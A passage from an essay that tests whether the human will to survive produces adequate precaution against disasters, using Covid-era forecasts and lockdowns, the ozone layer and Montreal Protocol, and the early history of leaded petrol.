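| Robin Hanson, an economist, on 19 March: little hope for governments that copied only the surface of China's policy | New Zealand, Germany and others suppressed the first wave with milder rules |
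| Behavioural scientists advising the British government: people would not obey a strict lockdown well enough | People complied more than the government had expected |
| British government modellers: London would run out of intensive care beds | It did not |

Stay-at-home orders in the United States surprised even specialists. Tara Kirk Sell, who studies health emergencies at Johns Hopkins University, told Robert Wiblin that she had doubted they were possible.

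The essay explains these mistakes by the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, a phrase taken from Terry Pratchett's comic novel *The Last Hero*. The effect is a strong aversion to immediate danger, which most governments and individuals share but cannot sustain once the danger recedes. It does not involve foresight. On this account, the pessimists were right that governments would plan badly but wrong to infer from this that people would do little.

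The death forecasts are the weakest evidence for it, because the virus also turned out to be milder than it first appeared. Early reports suggested that 10–20% of infected people would need a hospital bed, while a later estimate from Imperial College London was 4.4%. If the higher rate had been right and hospitals had overflowed, far more people would have died. The essay acknowledges this, but notes that the virus being milder cannot explain why experts were also wrong about whether governments would impose lockdowns and whether people would obey them.

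A bigger difficulty is that the forecasts were chosen afterwards for being too gloomy, much as Adams listed disasters that never happened. Plenty of people were too optimistic. In late February President Trump said that the 15 known American cases would soon be close to zero. The essay also praises a blog post for predicting that "every modern population will take draconian measures" before it lets its hospitals collapse. The post was right about that, but it also said that Covid would probably never spread unchecked around the world and that China was unlikely to see high numbers again. Most people in the world have since caught the virus, and it swept through China at the end of 2022.

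So the forecasts show that an informed group underestimated the reaction, but not that people in general do. They also provide little evidence about how long such a reaction lasts.

### Why R stayed near 1

During the spring and early summer of 2020, R hovered close to 1 in the United States and in many other places without a firm national policy. This was odd, because nothing about the virus makes that value especially likely. The essay attributes it to feedback: people became frightened and stayed at home when cases rose, which lowered R, then relaxed and went out again when cases fell, which raised it.

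A hypothetical example shows how many people can die under such a balance. Suppose R0 is 3, and people cut their contacts by a third of their normal level for each daily death per million inhabitants. At one daily death per million, R is 2 and the epidemic grows. At two, people have cut their contacts by two-thirds, R is 1, and the epidemic stays level. In a country of 330 million, that means 660 deaths a day, or about 240,000 a year, for as long as the balance lasts. The feedback prevents explosive growth, but deaths stay high enough to frighten people into keeping their contacts low.

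That level can rise. American Covid deaths averaged about 2,200 a day at the peak in April 2020 and about 1,100 at the summer peak, but more than 3,000 in January 2021. Some of the increase came from winter, when people spend more time indoors. People had also grown tired of restrictions, and some had become used to the danger, a reaction Alice warns about in awestover's dialogue on AI.

The feedback also works only on dangers with a short latency. Covid deaths usually came about three weeks after infection, so the evening news gave people a slightly outdated but usable measure of their risk. But even a three-week delay let the virus spread widely. In March 2020 infections in Europe were doubling every three or four days, which allows about six doublings in three weeks. By the time a city noticed its first deaths, it might have had 64 times as many infections as when those people caught the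 virus. When the latency is decades, as with tobacco, people can't use deaths to guide their behavior in time.

### Fear and the law

The feedback account assumes that people acted on their own fear and were not just obeying orders. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) measured how much of the fall in American business activity came from fear and how much from orders. They used mobile phone records to count visits to more than 2.25 million shops, restaurants and other businesses from March to the middle of May 2020.

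Visits to businesses fell by 60%. Governments issued stay-at-home orders when the virus was spreading and people were most afraid, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute most of the fall to the orders without separating out the effect of fear. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared similar businesses in the same local area during the same week, on opposite sides of a legal border. In the Quad Cities, for example, Illinois ordered residents of Moline and Rock Island to stay at home, while residents of Davenport and Bettendorf, across the Mississippi in Iowa, were never under such an order.

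Visits fell sharply on both sides of such borders, and the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point drop. Customers began to stay away before the orders took effect, stayed away more where more people had died nearby, and moved from crowded shops to quieter ones. When states lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

This is strong support for the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, but calling everything outside those 7 points "voluntary" overstates it. The method cannot detect anything that affected both sides of a border equally. If the Illinois order also alarmed people in Iowa, or a presidential press conference kept people in both states at home, the result would be counted as private choice. The study also left out factories and schools, where an order may matter more than in shops. Shop visits are only a rough guide to infections, since people could still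 meet at home.

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* cites an Imperial College estimate that lockdowns had saved 3 million lives in Europe. The estimate compared what happened with a scenario in which people carried on as normal while the virus spread. Goolsbee and Syverson's evidence suggests that people would have changed their behavior even without lockdowns, so the 3 million is better read as the combined effect of lockdowns and people's fear of the virus.

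### How well the reaction worked

The WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, while governments had reported 5.4 million Covid deaths. Excess deaths are those beyond the number expected from earlier years, so they include people who died of Covid without being tested. The toll was a small fraction of what the most pessimistic forecasters had feared. The essay's preferred forecasts kept the total below 10 million, which held for reported deaths but not for estimated excess deaths.

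Adequate precaution means preventing most of the avoidable harm. Most countries reacted strongly enough to avoid the worst outcome, but too late to prevent most of the deaths. New Zealand gives some idea of how much harm countries could avoid. It closed its border in March 2020, stopped the virus from spreading, and reopened only after most people had been vaccinated. About as many people died there in those two years as would have died without a pandemic. New Zealand had the advantages of being an island nation of five million, but Britain is also an island, and its public inquiry concluded in November 2025 that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total.

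Vaccines were the most impressive part of the reaction. Companies and governments produced several in less than a year, and researchers have estimated that they prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use. A defender of the will-to-survive argument can fairly say that few people thought this possible in February 2020. But this late reaction succeeded in an area where scientists had already prepared. They had been working for years on mRNA, the genetic instructions in the fastest vaccines, and had learned from SARS and MERS which part of a coronavirus a vaccine should target.

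Self-interest accounts for much of the rest, because people who stayed at home were protecting themselves. But that protection was worth far more to the old than to the young. The virus killed about 1 in 10,000 infected 25-year-olds and nearly 5 in 100 infected 75-year-olds. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding infection was worth about $1,000 to a 25-year-old and more than $450,000 to a 75-year-old. A purely selfish 25-year-old would have gone back to bars fairly soon, and could then have started a chain of infections that killed several strangers.

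Many young people stayed at home for months anyway, so they were not purely selfish. Still, we can't assume people would react as strongly to a danger that no one can reduce by hiding. Jones found that Americans should have given up far more than the 4% of GDP they did, which also suggests that people's fear for themselves did not lead them to give up as much as the country's safety was worth.

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* sets limits on its own idea. People slowed this virus because its R0 was only moderately high. The essay argues that the same effort would have stopped a virus with an R0 of 1.5 to 2 completely, and would have been hopeless against one with an R0 of 8. Its figures allow a rough check. European lockdowns brought R down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the one in Wuhan brought it to 0.4. If each level of effort blocks the same share of infections from any virus, the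 results are:

| Level of effort | R if R0 is 1.75 | R if R0 is 3.5 (Covid in 2020) | R if R0 is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned feedback | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| European lockdown | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Wuhan lockdown | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Only the Wuhan lockdown would have kept R below 1 against the most infectious virus, and it would barely have done so. The Omicron variant of Covid, which some researchers think had an R0 of 8 or more, came close to testing this in 2022. Shanghai stopped an outbreak that spring by confining most of its 25 million people to their homes for about two months. By November, outbreaks in many Chinese cities were escaping control, and in December the government stopped trying to contain the virus.

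The author names other weaknesses. The effect does nothing for advance planning, which requires people to act before they are afraid. It depends on people knowing how much danger they currently face, and would weaken if they could not agree on the facts. It may also be stronger for infectious disease than for other threats, because people remember past epidemics and feel instinctive disgust at contagion, whereas a catastrophe from a new technology would be unfamiliar.

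### Preparing for the next one

Countries have only started to prepare for another pandemic since Covid, which suggests that a disaster is not enough to make them prepare. On 20 May 2025, WHO members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement. Under it, manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic and reserve another 10% for the WHO at cost.

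None of this is in force. Countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). They have been negotiating the annex since July 2025.

The dispute is about who must share first. Many new diseases appear in poorer countries, while richer countries have most of the vaccine factories. During Covid, poorer countries shared samples quickly but were the last to get vaccines. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from the region within days. African countries therefore want to keep control of their samples and data until manufacturers have signed binding contracts to share the benefits. The European Union prefers open databases and several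 routes of access. Its negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained that the annex was holding the whole agreement "hostage".

Richer and poorer countries both see the danger of another pandemic and want protection from it. They have failed to coordinate because each side fears that if it gives up its bargaining power first, the other will not reciprocate. After Covid, the poorer countries have good grounds for that fear.

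Urgency has not settled the annex either. After the original deadline of May 2026 was missed, the WHO appealed to world leaders (*Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations*, 2026). A round of talks in September ended without consensus even on which pathogens the annex should cover. Ramakrishnan found delegates calm and moving closer together, and a few said the stakes were too high to hurry (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged them to accept a system that works and improve it later (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). They now hope to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

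The United States will not be among them for now. It left the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice, and withdrew its funding. Congress had created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, but Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reports that after departures over the summer, the White House had no senior official for the subject. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* describes a similar retreat at the government's main institute for infectious diseases.

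The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., also cancelled nearly $500 million of research on mRNA vaccines, arguing that they protect poorly against infections of the nose and throat. Madad replies in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* that the decision puts millions of lives at risk. Kennedy's objection doesn't address the technology's main advantage in a pandemic, which is speed. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic code.

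American states and local communities have lost $11.4 billion in pandemic funding since January 2025, according to *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026). The administration can partly defend the cuts, because Congress had provided much of the money to fight Covid and the emergency was over. But health departments were also using it for laboratories and disease tracking, and cutting those after an emergency is the neglect that the WHO and World Bank panel had complained about.

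An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in mid-May 2026 has tested the world's readiness. By 2 December it had caused 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Scientists have known about the Bundibugyo virus, which causes this outbreak, since 2007, but the Ebola vaccine approved in 2019 protects against a different species. Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026) reports that African and WHO officials want $1.58 billion for the response up to May 2027, several times what the United States saved by cancelling its vaccine research.

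The outbreak has grown at a steady pace. By 7 September the WHO had counted 6,757 cases, an average of nearly 60 a day since the start. Over the next twelve weeks the average was about 67 a day. Each round of Ebola infections takes roughly two weeks, so an R of 1.3 would have multiplied the number of new cases per day almost fivefold over those twelve weeks. R must have been close to 1, unless overstretched laboratories were missing a growing share of the cases.

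That resembles the American pattern of 2020, with enough caution to prevent explosive spread but not enough to end the outbreak. Some of the caution comes from health workers, who are following up 79–84% of patients' contacts each week against a target of 95%. War, displacement and a shortage of transport keep them from reaching the rest. So does fear, which the WHO lists among the obstacles to its work. Frightened people may avoid strangers and funerals, which slows Ebola, but they may also hide from the health workers trying to trace it.

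## Ozone depletion: a slow threat that was met

People hid from Covid because its deaths came within weeks. The chemicals that thin the ozone layer do much of their harm decades after their release, and when governments agreed to cut them in 1987, nobody could have named anyone they had killed. Countries have since stopped nearly all production of the chemicals for uses that release them into the air. The case is probably the best support for Adams's law of slow-moving disasters. It is also a harder test of the will-to-survive argument than the year 2000 date fault, because the chemicals were profitable and their makers disputed the danger.

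### From a spray can to a cancer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed them in 1928 to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams, air conditioners and cleaning fluids for electronics.

CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing, and the same property makes them dangerous higher up. Rain doesn't wash them out of the air. Over several years, winds carry some of them to the stratosphere, where most of the world's ozone lies between about 15 and 35 kilometres above the ground. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, and it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that burns skin. At that height ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule, which starts a cycle of two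 reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms. It then loses that atom to a free oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine unchanged and able to destroy more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules, perhaps 100,000, before it leaves the stratosphere.

The chlorine spends most of its time in compounds that don't attack ozone. But in the Antarctic winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over the continent. Clouds form in this air, and reactions on the cloud particles turn the chlorine back into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys most of the ozone at some heights within weeks. The resulting ozone hole is a patch of thin ozone that fills in again by early summer.

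The harm from CFCs comes late for two reasons. First, CFC-12, once the most common refrigerant, lasts about 100 years on average, so more than half of what escaped in 1970 is still in the air. Second, although ultraviolet light damages crops within a season, it usually takes decades of exposure to cause skin cancer or cataracts. CFCs released from a can of hairspray in 1970 may therefore add slightly to the number of skin cancers in the 2040s.

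### Acting on a calculation

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the theory in June 1974. They based it on laboratory measurements and a model of the atmosphere, and no one had yet detected any ozone loss. CFC makers called the theory unproven. DuPont, the largest of them, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. One trade magazine speculated that Rowland might work for the KGB.

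Many American consumers switched from aerosols to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays before the harm from CFCs was proven. S.C. Johnson, a large maker of household products, gave up CFCs in 1975, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The ban mattered worldwide because Americans used almost half of all CFCs in the mid-1970s, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a legal scholar's comparison of the ozone and climate treaties (Sunstein, 2007).

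Then progress stalled. Sweden, Norway and Canada restricted sprays too, but most of Europe and Japan did much less. CFCs were harder to replace in their remaining uses, such as refrigeration. The danger also seemed to be shrinking. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that ozone would eventually fall by 16.5% if emissions continued unchanged, but by 1984 it had cut the estimate to 2–4%. The Reagan administration shelved a plan to limit the other uses, DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes, and world production of CFCs, which had dipped after 1974, began to rise again.

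| Date | Step | What scientists knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | United States bans most CFC sprays | Theory and laboratory work; no loss of ozone detected |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention: countries promise research and cooperation, but no cuts | The same, with lower estimates of the danger |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic hole | Cause unknown |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: richer countries to halve CFCs by 1999 | NASA satellites had confirmed the hole; cause disputed |
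| March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will leave the business | A large scientific panel blames CFCs and finds losses over the northern hemisphere too |
| 1990 | London amendment: end CFCs by 2000, with a fund for poorer countries | Cause established |
| 1992 | Copenhagen amendment: richer countries to finish by 1996 | Cause established |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment: cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare ozone but warm the climate | HFCs' warming effect established |

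The British Antarctic Survey found the hole with a ground instrument it had used at one remote station since the 1950s. October ozone levels there had fallen by about 40% in a decade. No model had predicted anything like it, and for two years some scientists blamed changing winds or the solar cycle. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. They signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. That day, a NASA research plane flying from Chile into the hole measured ozone dropping almost exactly where chlorine monoxide rose, which persuaded most of the remaining doubters.

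The consumer response in 1975, the American spray-can ban and the promise to halve CFC production therefore all came before anyone had firmly linked the ozone hole to CFCs. They show foresight that the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect can't explain. The hole may have played some part in 1987, since delegates had seen the satellite pictures, whatever they agreed to discuss. But the pictures can't explain the spray-can ban, which came seven years before them. They better explain why countries moved from halving CFCs to ending them within three years of the Protocol.

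### Why the United States could afford to go first

Sunstein argues that ordinary self-interest drove American policy. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the cuts in the Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion. If every country made them, Americans would gain $3,575 billion, mostly because fewer of them would die of skin cancer. If only the United States made the cuts, Americans would still gain $1,373 billion, or 65 times the cost.

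The United States would therefore have gained by cutting its CFCs even if every other country had cheated, so it did not face a prisoners' dilemma. A rough calculation shows that this was because of its size. A country with one-fiftieth of the American population and the same CFC use per person would pay a fiftieth as much for its cuts. Those cuts would protect a fiftieth as much ozone, and that ozone would shield a fiftieth as many of its own citizens, so the country's benefit would be only 1/2,500 of the American figure. That is about 1.3 times its cost, compared with 65 times for the United States. A country half that size would lose money by acting alone, even though its people want to avoid cancer as much as Americans do.

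On ozone, the American government came fairly close to being the single planner in Jones's model. The cost was also small. The $21 billion was about 0.4% of US output in 1988 alone, whereas Jones's baseline for AI is spending 15.8% of output every year for a decade.

Cost-benefit analysis may not have decided the matter. *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, Daniel Magraw's reply to Sunstein, argues that such analysis is unreliable. It also disputes Sunstein's account of what motivates governments, which may act for reasons the analysis leaves out. The Reagan administration was divided. In 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, preferred to encourage the use of hats, sunscreen and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed may have helped the treaty as much as the analysis did.

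The benefits also went largely to people who were not yet born. The EPA counted cancers as far ahead as 2165, so the result depends heavily on how much future benefits are discounted. Preventing $1 million of harm 80 years from now is worth about $205,000 today at a discount rate of 2% a year, but only about $9,500 at 6%. Sunstein concedes that the government's fairly low rate can be read as a degree of altruism towards later generations of Americans. The gain was 65 times the cost, so it would still have exceeded the cost at a considerably higher rate. But a 60-year-old voter in 1988 had little to fear from CFCs, so the wish to stay alive gave that voter little reason to support the treaty.

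Europe provides a better test of the self-interest account than anything that happened in Washington. Europeans were as prone to skin cancer as Americans and had read the same research, yet Britain and France, both home to large CFC producers, resisted deep cuts through most of the negotiations. American companies had already lost the spray-can market and wanted their foreign rivals to face the same restrictions. The European Community still made sprays with CFCs and exported much of what it produced. It accepted a full phase-out only in 1989. Since the danger to health was similar, the two sides differed until then mainly because their industries had different interests.

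### DuPont changes its mind

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The scientific panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out production.

DuPont's defenders can say that it kept its 1975 promise. One of its scientists had worked with the panel, and nine days is a quick response to bad news. Critics point out that CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and that it could expect to sell the substitutes for more. Both accounts fit the dates. They differ on what DuPont would have done if CFCs had brought in half its revenue, which no one can know.

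The substitutes explain the 13 years before 1988 better than they explain the nine days. DuPont knew of promising compounds by the late 1970s, but they would have cost several times as much as CFCs. A refrigerator maker that switched would have lost customers to competitors that did not, so there was no market for safer compounds while CFCs were legal. In 1986, DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created the demand. Companies that faced the same rule could all switch without losing customers to one another, much as the firms in Gan's model could slow down together.

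American companies led the technical work on substitutes, as Sunstein says, but mostly after governments had made it clear that the old product would be phased out.

### Bringing in everyone else

Small and poor countries remained a problem because they had little to gain by acting alone. If they had stayed outside the treaty, factories could have moved there and kept making CFCs for export. The economist Scott Barrett explains how the treaty dealt with them in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009). The treaty limited consumption as well as production, and it gave poorer countries permanent obligations from the start but more time to meet them. Most important, it penalised countries that didn't join and paid poorer members.

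Under the Protocol, members stopped buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later stopped selling to them. They would also refuse products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose joining would cost a small country $30 million a year, and its own cuts would bring it $1 million in health benefits. Without a trade penalty, it would stay out. If it stood to lose $100 million of trade a year when every other country was a member, and proportionately less when only some were, it would join once members accounted for more than 29% of its trade. Each country that joins raises that share for the rest, so the penalty turns a free-rider problem into a coordination game.

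Payments further reduce the share of a country's trade that must be with members before it gains by joining. If a fund covers $25 million of the cost, the same country gains once that share exceeds 4%. China and India, which refused to sign in 1987, joined after governments agreed in London in 1990 to set up such a fund.

Threats of this kind often fail because carrying them out hurts the side that makes them. Here the members stood to lose little by refusing a few products, and doing so would have protected their own manufacturers from cheaper goods made with CFCs. Barrett calls the sanctions so credible "that they never had to be used". That makes their effect hard to prove, because countries might have joined without them. The order in which countries joined is at least consistent with Barrett's view. Every country has now ratified the Protocol.

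The payments have been modest. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. That is about $230 million a year for more than 140 countries.

### How complete the success is

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The ozone itself recovers much more slowly. It should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment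 of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year can mislead in either direction. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with 36.7 million tons of ozone missing at its peak, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (World Meteorological Organization, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. It averaged 25 million square kilometres during the peak season (NOAA, 2026), more than twice the area of the United States. On 17 October, the ozone above the South Pole would have formed a layer about one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, compared with the usual three millimetres or so over the rest of the world.

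Weather caused most of that swing, as an unusually large polar vortex spread the cold air over a wider area in 2026. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. According to Paul Newman, a leader of NASA's ozone research, the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if these chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

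The world acted early and strongly enough to count as taking adequate precaution, but only because governments strengthened the original treaty. In 1996 a team of Dutch and American researchers estimated how skin cancer cases in the United States and north-western Europe would change under different controls. With no controls, cases would quadruple by 2100. Under the Montreal Protocol as signed in 1987, they would double. Under the Copenhagen amendment, they would peak at about 10% above normal around 2060. The amended treaty therefore avoids nearly all of the extra cancers. The treaty worked because governments could tighten it every few years as evidence came in, without starting again.

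The remaining 10% results from the delay. Richer countries ended CFC production 22 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and poorer ones had until 2010. Reasonable doubts explain some of that delay, but when progress stalled in the early 1980s, the theory was already sound and only the size of the effect was in question.

Cheating has been rare. In 2018 American scientists reported that CFC-11, used to make foam, was disappearing from the air too slowly. This implied that emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before 2013, even though reported production was close to zero. Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China, and investigators found Chinese foam factories that used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. China closed plants and tightened inspections, and by 2019 emissions had dropped back.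 The factory owners presumably wanted to avoid skin cancer too, but it took atmospheric monitoring and government enforcement to stop them.

That kind of detection may be getting harder. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery. At the Kigali meeting, members could not agree on how to set up new stations in poorly covered regions or on further measures against illegal trade.

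A legal gap now does more damage than the cheating did. The Protocol exempts feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making something else, because experts in the 1990s expected only about 0.5% to leak and their use to decline. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates the typical leak at 3.6%, and feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Because the leak rate is about seven times what the experts expected and use is 2.6 times its 2000 level, emissions are about 19 times what they would have expected from steady use. If this continues, chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere outside the polar regions will return to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066.

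Much of the growth comes from making plastics and newer refrigerants, including some that replace the HFCs covered by the Kigali Amendment. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who helped to explain the ozone hole, told MIT that the feedstocks are "a bug in the system". The members have known about the higher leaks for several years. Closing the gap would cost manufacturers money and give the public a slightly thicker ozone layer for a few years, a much less attractive bargain than the one in 1987.

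The Kigali Amendment is going fairly well. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and almost all members have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### The same governments on another gas

Carbon dioxide resembles CFCs, Sunstein observes, in that many countries emit it, it stays in the air for a very long time and no country can deal with it alone. In 1988, the year after the Montreal Protocol, a conference in Toronto called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to do so. None did, Barrett reports, and world emissions rose by a third. The US Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, but in 1997 it voted 95–0 against the kind of climate treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol.

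People's will to survive did not weaken between the two votes. Sunstein explains the difference by what each treaty seemed to offer Americans: Montreal promised them far more than it cost, and influential studies of Kyoto found the reverse. Barrett puts more weight on enforcement, because Kyoto had no serious penalty for missing its targets. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a country that expects to lose by a treaty will also refuse to accept serious penalties. Magraw's objection that Sunstein plays down the differences between the problems is also fair, because a few companies made CFCs while nearly everybody burns fuel.

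Defenders of the will-to-survive argument can still find a good deal of support in the ozone case. Most of the trillions in benefits that the EPA estimated came from the value of lives saved, so there would have been little benefit if people had not cared about dying. The consumers who gave up their sprays in 1975 are even better evidence, because none of them could have noticed the difference to their own skin. But changing deodorant was a small sacrifice, and after making it the public let the matter drop for years. People wanted to live throughout, but policy moved when a substitute was in sight, when the largest producer's home government stood to gain even by acting alone, and when staying outside the treaty became expensive.

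Some luck in the chemistry also helped. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the world could have faced an ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s. Molina and Rowland's warning would have come too late to prevent that.

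## Leaded fuel: early deaths and a late ban

Thomas Midgley, who helped to develop CFCs, had earlier invented leaded petrol. In December 1921, at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, he found that adding a few grams of a lead compound to a gallon of petrol made car engines run better. For more than forty years nobody suspected that CFCs did any harm, but people had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous, and scientists warned about its use in petrol before the first gallon went on sale. Americans still burned leaded petrol in their cars for more than sixty years.

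### In the engine and in the body

A petrol engine squeezes a mixture of air and fuel and lights it with a spark. The harder it squeezes, the more work it gets out of each gallon, but if it squeezes too hard, part of the mixture explodes too early. This early explosion, called knocking after the noise it makes, wastes power and damages the engine, as Sutton explains in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*. Tetraethyl lead breaks apart in the hot cylinder and forms fine particles that interrupt the reactions behind the early explosion. A penny's worth of it was enough to treat a gallon of fuel. The lead then left through the exhaust as dust, which people breathed in and which settled on streets and soil.

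The body has no use for lead but treats it much like calcium and stores it in the bones for decades. Lead raises blood pressure and damages the heart and kidneys in adults, and it disrupts brain development in children. Doctors measure lead in micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). According to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*, stomach pain, clumsiness and other obvious symptoms usually appear in children only at 60 µg/dL or more.

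Much smaller amounts of lead lower a child's intelligence. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study in which IQ fell by 7.4 points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 µg/dL, and by only another 2.5 points between 10 and 30. Most of the IQ loss can therefore occur at levels too low for a doctor to notice anything wrong.

### The refinery deaths

In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang over busy streets. One official wanted to investigate, but the director of the division responsible refused, on the grounds that the work might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the makers about safety, Midgley replied that they had considered the question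 very seriously but had collected no experimental data. *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz's history of the controversy, recounts these events. Sales began in February 1923.

Midgley himself had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. Few people knew more about the compound, and his own life was at stake, but he kept promoting it. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite him as one of several clever people who persuaded themselves that something dangerous was safe.

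General Motors, its chemical partner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey made or sold the additive, and in 1924 they set up the Ethyl Corporation to market it. That October, workers at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Within five days, five of the 49 workers there were dead and 35 more were seriously ill. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, counts seven deaths at Bayway and at least a dozen more at the General Motors and DuPont plants. A supervisor suggested that the men had gone insane from working too hard. At a press conference, Midgley washed his hands in the pure additive and told reporters that he could do so every day without risk.

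New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and other places banned the sale of leaded petrol, and New Jersey closed the plant. The will-to-survive argument predicts this quick response when people can see the victims and agree on the cause.

DuPont's plant at Deepwater, also in New Jersey, shows how a company can hide even violent illness. The *New York Times* found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning there in two years. Workers called the plant "the House of the Butterflies" because so many snatched at imaginary insects. One victim, Frank Durr, started working for DuPont at 12 and died at 37. The local paper printed nothing about his death. Its editor told the *Times* that DuPont suppressed news of the plant. The company had great influence over the hospital that treated the sick.

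### Seven months and 252 men

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petrol. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted a month earlier that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, pointed out that inspectors could control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country.

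The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales that month, and Cumming appointed a committee of leading scientists. Its researchers examined 252 men in Ohio:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Garage and filling station workers handling it | 57 |
| Similar drivers and garage workers using unleaded petrol | 57 |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 |

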